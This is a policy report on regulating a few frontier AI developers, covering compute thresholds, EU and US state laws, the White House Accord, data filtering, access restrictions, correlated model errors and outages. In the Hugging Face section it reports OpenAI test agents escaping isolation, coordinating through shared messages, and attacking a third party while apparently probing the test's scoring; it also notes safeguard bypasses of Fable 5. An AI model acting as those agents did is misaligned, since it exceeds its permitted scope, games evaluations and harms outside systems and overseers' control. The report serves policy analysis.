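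A safety framework is a company's published plan for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe and for reducing the risk. The states mainly require the company to publish a plan and follow it, and they don't set a maximum level of risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois is the first state to also require annual independent audits. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

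The AI Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. In the first, providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission uses 10²³ training operations as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. Models above 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

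Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares US state laws, which have much smaller fines and different deadlines for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
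|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | About 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for safety duties | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developers covered | No official count; more than 30 received information requests | No official count; probably a handful | No official count; probably a handful | No official count; probably a handful |
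| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary; above 10²⁵, testing, risk reduction and security | Safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, transparency reports, registration | The same as New York, plus whistleblower protection and annual audits |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
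| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Commission reviewing companies' replies | In force | Registration open | Signed, not yet in force |

Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, originally barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a plan in November to let stricter state laws survive. The other sponsor has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. President Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No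 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the attempts to override state laws so far has been a statute.

### What a small number of firms makes possible

A high compute threshold suits AI because the most capable models have needed very large training runs, which few companies can afford. It would work poorly in an industry where thousands of small firms did the most dangerous work. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, published after the Illinois law passed, counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations. A state can therefore cover most frontier capability without requiring paperwork from every software company.

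Having few developers also keeps the regulator's reading manageable. New York and Illinois ask each large developer for a summary, every three months, of its assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Five developers would send a state 20 summaries a year, which a small office could read carefully, while fifty would send 200. These summaries matter because companies use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them.

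Illinois makes large developers pay a proportional share of its administrative costs, which is easy to collect from a few rich companies. But the regulator's budget then comes from the companies it supervises, and if one stops operating in Illinois, the others have to pay more.

A state with few developers can also have influence well beyond its borders. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in practice means every major frontier developer. A company is unlikely to leave the New York market to avoid publishing a safety framework, and once the framework is online, people everywhere can read it.

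### The number of models will grow

The current handful of models is projected to grow quickly. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ (both 90 per cent intervals). These are counts of models, and one developer may release several a year, so 30 models might come from only six or seven firms.

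Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has computing capacity equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips, which shows why the numbers should rise. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, that many chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours. No company would put its entire fleet on one training run, but the largest developers can now clearly go well past that threshold. A company with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶, but only 29 to reach the EU's threshold.

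Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The regulator's workload would stay small, but a model could stop being covered just because a competitor had trained a much bigger one, even though the model was no less dangerous than before.

From January 2027, a California state department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, but legislators would still have to pass them. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the threshold itself, which should be quicker.

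### A capable model below every threshold

The threshold also misses efficient models. DeepSeek published the parameters of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and reported results similar to those of OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. R1 was a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute can be estimated with a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

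V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is one thirtieth of the American threshold and one third of the EU's. The extra training for R1 would have had to use about twice as much compute as the original run to bring the total to even 10²⁵.

The three state laws would not have covered R1 even if they had been in force. The AI Act's basic duties could apply to it, though open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, but it would have to identify the model first, and by then people could have downloaded it.

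R1 is nearly two years old, and some later open-weight models have probably used more compute. Regulators often can't tell, because developers don't have to publish the figure and many don't. The state laws rely on developers to determine that they are above the threshold and then file reports. That is reasonable for a company with offices in San Francisco, but less so for one in Hangzhou with no American staff. Open-weight models follow the closed frontier after a lag, so a law that misses them mainly postpones the risks it addresses.

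The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with 10²⁷ operations and sell nothing. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. The law adds the revenue of "affiliates", which it defines by control, so it would not count the revenue of a cloud company that owned a minority stake in the start-up but did not control it.

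### The first year of the EU's rules

The EU has the most evidence on compliance because its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that companies can follow to show compliance. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

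Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses the Code must still comply with the law, but it has to prove its compliance in some other way, which the Commission has to assess individually. Because there are so few leading developers, one refusal leaves a more noticeable gap than it might if the regulator were dealing with hundreds.

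The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August and says that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training-data summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

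Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety measures from more than 30 companies, so it is unclear how many companies received questions on safety. The recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission has not named them. A request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

No one appears to have been fined under any of the four laws by early December 2026. This is little evidence of whether the laws work, because two were not yet in force and the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months. Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to make it comply.

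It is more informative that, after a year of legal duties without fines, more than 30 companies had not published a document that the law describes fairly clearly. Some of them may have had only older models and so more time. The best-known developers were easier to deal with, since most had signed the Code and could be expected to talk to the AI Office. Enforcement seems harder outside the group of large, visible companies.

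### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 36 worked only on the five frontier developers on Epoch AI's list, each developer would have about seven people assigned to it. The unit can also consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. But each of the five companies was using the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, and the unit also has to cover Chinese and European developers.

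New York is building its AI regulator almost from scratch. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help the office review safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, less than half of what Google spent on compute to train Gemini Ultra in 2023.

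A regulator needs access to the companies it regulates, but it doesn't need to match their resources, because testing a model costs much less than training one. The Commission can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The American states depend much more on what developers choose to write. California's large developers send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, which stay confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A regulator that reads only the summary can't easily tell whether the assessment was done well.

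The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see more than the state does. Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to work on their premises and take no notes. The state and the public receive a redacted report. Redaction protects trade secrets and perhaps the public, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But the state must trust an auditor whom the developer chose and paid.

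Whistleblowers can give regulators information they would otherwise miss. California and Illinois protect some employees who report serious dangers, and the AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other firms' models. When there are few developers, a regulator can get to know each company's staff and methods. But employees also have few other places to work, so speaking up may put their careers at greater risk than it would in a larger industry.

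The definition of an incident also limits what states learn. Under the Illinois law, a "critical safety incident" requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage), or a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A break-in that injured nobody and did modest damage would count only if it met the deception test, so a developer could comply with the law without reporting a case like this one.

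The fines would not worry a large company much either. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum is $600 million and New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.015 per cent of revenue. California legislators cut the maximum in their bill from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois bars large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. Bad publicity and questions from investors may do more than the fines to make companies comply with the state laws.

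### The White House Accord

The federal government used the small number of developers differently, by asking their chief executives to sign a page of promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* prints most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

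1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether it gets into computer systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system and receives the auditors' reports.

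The accord has no penalties, common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then.

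If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. A government could hardly have arranged this so quickly with 200 developers. Two months after signing, officials could gather all the signatories in one room and ask for progress.

The accord did not solve the harder problems of enforcement and coverage. Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers did not sign it, and the controls don't seem to apply to the wider industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) observes. The auditor does not have to publish anything. Under the accord, a company that drops its auditor next year would face criticism but no fine. It might face a claim for misleading the public, since the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible deceptive practices, but nobody has tested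 such a claim.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, which would have helped the Commission hold it to an enforceable law, but signed an accord with no legal force. A high rate of voluntary participation can just mean that the promises are easy to make.

Private dealings between a government and a few companies also exclude everyone else. The White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026 to clear up confusion over its rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept its rulebook private. As a result, smaller developers can't prepare for the rules, and the public can't check whether they are strict. Lobbying over the public laws at least leaves drafts and filings that outsiders can compare.

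### Training data

Data needs separate treatment because a developer can comply with every rule on models while using material that makes them dangerous. The three state frontier laws do not require developers to disclose training data, although a separate California law, AB 2013, makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of theirs. The AI Act has the most developed summary requirement. Under the Commission's template, large companies list the top tenth of the web domains they copied, ranked by the amount of content.

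The summary helps a newspaper find out whether a developer copied its site, but it isn't much use for safety, because a list of domains doesn't show whether the material included instructions for growing a dangerous virus. To find out, a regulator would need to search the dataset or examine the filters the developer used.

The strongest evidence that a shared source can make correction easier comes from LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.85 billion links to images with captions. The German non-profit LAION compiled it from a public web archive, and developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material and that outside organisations had confirmed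 1,008 cases.

LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel's work. That is about one link in 2.6 million, so users of the dataset were unlikely to find one by chance. Because many developers had used the same source, one investigation uncovered the problem for all of them, and one organisation could fix it. If each developer had privately collected its own images, investigators would have needed access to every company's collection.

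The correction did not change copies of the old list that people had already downloaded, the images they had collected from it, or the models already trained on those images. LAION let users compare the two versions and delete the entries it had removed, but it couldn't make them do so. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards. Runway, which published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using and sharing it.

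LAION could act quickly because it published the list and wanted to fix it, but the correction still took eight months. A shared dataset therefore gives a regulator one organisation to contact about future downloads, but the number of people holding old copies grows until someone notices the error. Concentration also makes the error spread further.

Filtering hazardous material out of the data before training avoids some of this trouble, because the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, they first removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the hazardous topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

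The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added only after training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning, but would have to find any missing knowledge and train the model on it.

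The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a user with the right scientific paper, or a search tool that finds it, can get around the filter. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one may work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering may suit biology better than hacking, because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge that customers want.

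None of the four laws specifically requires developers to filter hazardous data, although the EU's Code gives filtering as an example of a safety measure. A filtering rule would be fairly easy to apply to the few companies that train frontier models from scratch, and an auditor could check the filter before training began. The rule would have to cover all of these companies, because a user who wants the missing knowledge could otherwise download an unfiltered model of similar ability.

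## The deployment layer: restricted access, shared errors and outages

A developer that keeps its model on servers it controls can decide who uses the model after training and change that decision within a day. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each used this power on their own initiative, and the US government used it against Anthropic.

### Limiting access to a hosted model

In early April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, from general release. According to Anthropic, it gave access to defenders through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. No regulator ordered this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. That month,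 after several weeks of work with the government and others, the company admitted about 150 more organisations, raising the number with access from about 50 to about 200 in two months. Security teams and biologists can now apply for access to a later version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A private list like this protects the companies on it first. A hospital or a small software firm has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products, and rivals left off the list might object under competition law.

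OpenAI restricted the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra before launch, so nobody lost access to them. On 1 September it announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give the restricted functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

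Other users would get Astra with stronger safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters are meant to catch some of the rest. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, so it has a financial interest in its own judgments about which customers are safe.

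The suspension of Claude Fable 5 was much more abrupt. Anthropic released it on 9 June with strong safeguards, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for selected partners. On 12 June an export-control order barred foreign nationals from both. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Commerce Department. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

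Amazon researchers had prompted the order by getting past Fable 5's safeguards and using it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, the government had removed one source of a capability that remained available elsewhere.

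The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and both effects reached every user at once.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's parameters on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the order. Anthropic could not have switched off those copies or added the new classifier to them, just as Runway could not withdraw the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people already had.

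The Fable 5 order is probably the clearest case of an American regulator imposing a real burden on a domestic developer. But it came three days after launch, when few customers could have built anything important on the model, so it does not show whether a regulator would switch off a system that hospitals depend on.

### Independent and shared errors

The classifier reached all users because they depended on one provider, and a mistake by that provider would reach them all too. Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "monoculture", after the farming practice of planting only one crop, which a single disease can destroy.

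Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available.

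As an invented example, suppose three people apply and only one is any good. A human evaluator ranks that person first 70 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. When either is wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. Two firms that share the algorithm's list hire its top two candidates. With separate human evaluators, the second firm takes a fresh look if the first has missed the good candidate, and it then picks correctly 77.5 per cent of the time. The chances that one of the firms hires the good candidate are

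shared algorithm: 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90

separate evaluators: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.775 ≈ 0.93

Both firms do worse when they share the algorithm than when each uses its own evaluator, even though the algorithm is better. If both use the algorithm, each has a 45 per cent chance of getting the good candidate, compared with 47 per cent if both use their own evaluators. But neither firm has a reason to switch back alone, because its chance would fall to 43 per cent if its rival kept the algorithm.

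Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, a more accurate algorithm exists that creates this trap. The proof assumes that when two independent lists disagree about the best candidate, a list's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate list. The theorem doesn't imply that every shared algorithm causes a loss. In the example, an algorithm that was right 90 per cent of the time would beat the separate evaluators.

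The losses may also be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a bound for a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to the common fear that a shared algorithm will shut people out of work altogether. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Raghavan is also an author of the original model.

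The reply about jobs doesn't carry over well to safety. One applicant's rejection leaves a job for another, but an attack that gets past one filter doesn't make the next filter any more likely to catch it. Suppose two filters each miss a fraction e of attacks and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The chance that both miss the same attack is

P(both miss) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

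If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, 1 per cent of attacks get past both when the filters' errors are independent. When their errors are identical, 10 per cent get past both, so the second filter adds no protection.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, covers more than 350 language models. It uses two sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models on about 12,000 questions and the other from 71 models on about 14,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average in the larger group of models, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. In the smaller group, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

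Comparing shared errors with random guessing can exaggerate how much models' failures are linked, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and independent models would tend to pick the same ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' answers to estimate how plausible each question's wrong answers were. They compared 703 pairs of models on ten sets of tests and still found more shared errors than chance would produce.

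Newer models also share mistakes. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 errors, 27 of them on the same passages. Independent errors would have overlapped on only two or three passages, though ambiguous passages may account for part of the difference. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models, so for nearly every passage, at least one model in this large and varied group was right.

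Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all gave wrong answers to 5.2 per cent of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A regulator who checked models only in pairs would therefore underestimate the chance that all of them fail together. However, the result rests on 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

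A second opinion from another medical AI system can mislead, because both systems may make the same mistake. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult cases from real patients, and in nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases a majority chose the same wrong option. On one X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture. These were unusual cases on which leading models tend to fail, so the figure is weak evidence of how often systems share errors in ordinary practice.

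*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found the highest correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82. These are also the least useful here, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they worked separately. When an unlikely event happens, any two sensible forecasters will have put its probability too low.

A customer might hope to avoid shared errors by buying from two developers. Several of the studies allow a comparison.

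| Study and measure | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: error correlation, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: error correlation, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026): error correlation when choosing the better of two answers | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 |
| *FinGREAT*: errors in common, as a share of all errors by either model | 64% (two Qwen models) | 63% (Fable 5.1 and Astra) |

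Sharing a developer makes little difference in any row. Kim and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among their 349 models, where a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture (the basic design) raised it by 7.6. In the group of 71, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, but agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The most accurate models may therefore be growing more alike, regardless of who makes them.

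This weakens the case for treating the number of developers as a safeguard. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, 4.8 per cent of attacks would get past both, nearly five times the rate for independent filters. Pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one could help more, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* puts the correlation for such pairs at only 0.07, which would let 1.6 per cent past both. But the open-weight models in the study were less accurate, and the most independent group of models did not always give the best majority vote.

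Tieman and Markou suggest choosing models by how differently they write. They measured this by compressing pairs of answers to open-ended questions with a program like those that shrink computer files, because two answers compress well together if they contain similar patterns. After they corrected for the mix of characters in each answer, the most different pairs of models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. A buyer could run this test without seeing inside either model, but nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a combined system safer.

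Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20 per cent got none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation with a fixed number of jobs, firms did best when they all used the newest models, because the models' accuracy outweighed the harm from their shared errors.

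### Outages and the Hugging Face attack

Shared suppliers can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's answers. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's database services disrupted its data centres in northern Virginia, and recovery took about 15 hours. Ookla, which owns the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports about over 3,500 companies in more than 60 countries. The AI search company Perplexity was among those that went offline.

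Those reports are only a rough measure of how many people noticed a problem, because one person can file several, and they don't measure harm. Amazon had 29 per cent of the cloud market at the time, but the fault began in one service in one region. Many companies elsewhere depended on that region without having chosen to, so market share is a poor guide to how far an outage will spread.

Buying from several AI developers doesn't always protect a business from outages. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A business that had paid for both as a precaution could have lost both for several hours.

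The suspension of Fable 5 lasted far longer than either technical failure. The law firm Steptoe concluded from it that its clients should not let anything critical depend on one tool or model. Anthropic applied a similar argument to regulators when it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", as Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* reports. Concentration let the government act quickly but also made its action more disruptive for people who had done nothing wrong.

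The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during a test in which OpenAI measured how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since agreed to buy. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

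In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. The agents were copies of one system given similar tasks, and they failed together on a scale that unrelated hackers would struggle to organise.

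The number of agents measures the size of the attack, not the damage to Hugging Face's users. The target still matters, because an attacker who broke into the site could in principle reach many of the developers who use it.

OpenAI's response shows the advantage of having one company in charge. OpenAI says it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that it had suitable protection but didn't use it in the test.

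OpenAI later simulated the test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56 per cent of runs without the production safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident and ran it on its own model. An outside tester would be better placed to look for other failures.

### A few testing firms

Few organisations have both the skills and the developers' trust to do that work. A small group of specialist testers can compare developers, recognise a fault they have seen before and warn other developers, but they can also repeat the same mistake at several companies.

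Meta and Google both had incidents in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills. The tests involved different models, and the shared contractor doesn't prove a shared cause. If Irregular had used the same faulty test environment for both, one repair would protect all its clients, and any client that had not yet had an incident would need a warning. If the companies had set up their own environments and made separate mistakes, changing the contractor would fix neither. A regulator investigating either case would need to compare the network settings, the instructions to the model and how the contract divided responsibility.

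Testers can also share software. Many use a language model to judge other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The bias was often greater when both models came from the same company. If several testing firms used the same popular judge, their reports could agree and still be wrong.

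A common standard creates a similar risk. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates a technique by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A shared scale might have prevented some of the confusion over Fable 5, when the developer and the government disagreed about how serious a bypass was. But if the scale underrates some kind of jailbreak, every company that follows it will give that kind too little attention.

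Several testers would help only if they worked differently. A regulator could require two firms to build their own test environments and use different judges, and could sometimes have people check the scores. This would cost more, but there are only a few developers to test.

### Whether one large provider is safer

A large provider may still be safer than many small ones. It can afford a round-the-clock security team, and it sees attacks on millions of users that a small company would never encounter. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. Hedden and Raghavan add that faults such as discrimination may be easier to find and remove when decisions come from a single algorithm, because investigators don't have to separate the effects of several.

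Suppose one large provider has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, while each of ten small providers with equal numbers of customers has a 5 per cent chance. A customer of the large provider is then five times less likely to experience a failure in a given year. But if the small providers fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰), while the large provider leaves every customer without service once in a hundred years on average.

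The better arrangement depends on the kind of harm. If ten failures that each affect one hospital are about as bad as one failure that affects ten, the large provider is better. But if patients can go to the next hospital when only one is affected, the simultaneous failure is much worse. The small providers may also be less independent than they look, since they could all rent computers from Amazon or build on the same model. Customers would then get the small firms' weaker security and still be exposed to a failure that affects all of them at once.

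Hedden and Raghavan propose putting several algorithms inside one system, which could match or beat a collection of separate ones, but they doubt whether this is practical. For AI services, one provider could run two different models and keep a third in reserve. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Anthropic already sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. This lets the user keep working, but both models become unavailable if Anthropic's servers go down.

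The incidents are not enough to determine which arrangement fails more often. Newspapers report an outage at Amazon within minutes but may never hear about one at a small hosting company, and nobody records the attacks that a good security team prevented. To calculate a failure rate, a regulator would need to know how many providers were operating, how long they ran, how many people used them and which failures they narrowly avoided. The four AI laws require developers to report serious incidents, but none appears to require the rest of this information.

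## Lobbying records and interviews on the influence of a few firms

The developers and chip companies that AI safety rules cover also try to shape those rules. Concentration could strengthen their influence, because a large company keeps more of the benefit when a rule changes in its favour. Suppose defeating a rule would save an industry B dollars, and a lobbying campaign costs c and raises the chance of defeat by Δp. A company that would receive a share s of the savings gains from paying for the whole campaign if

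s × Δp × B > c

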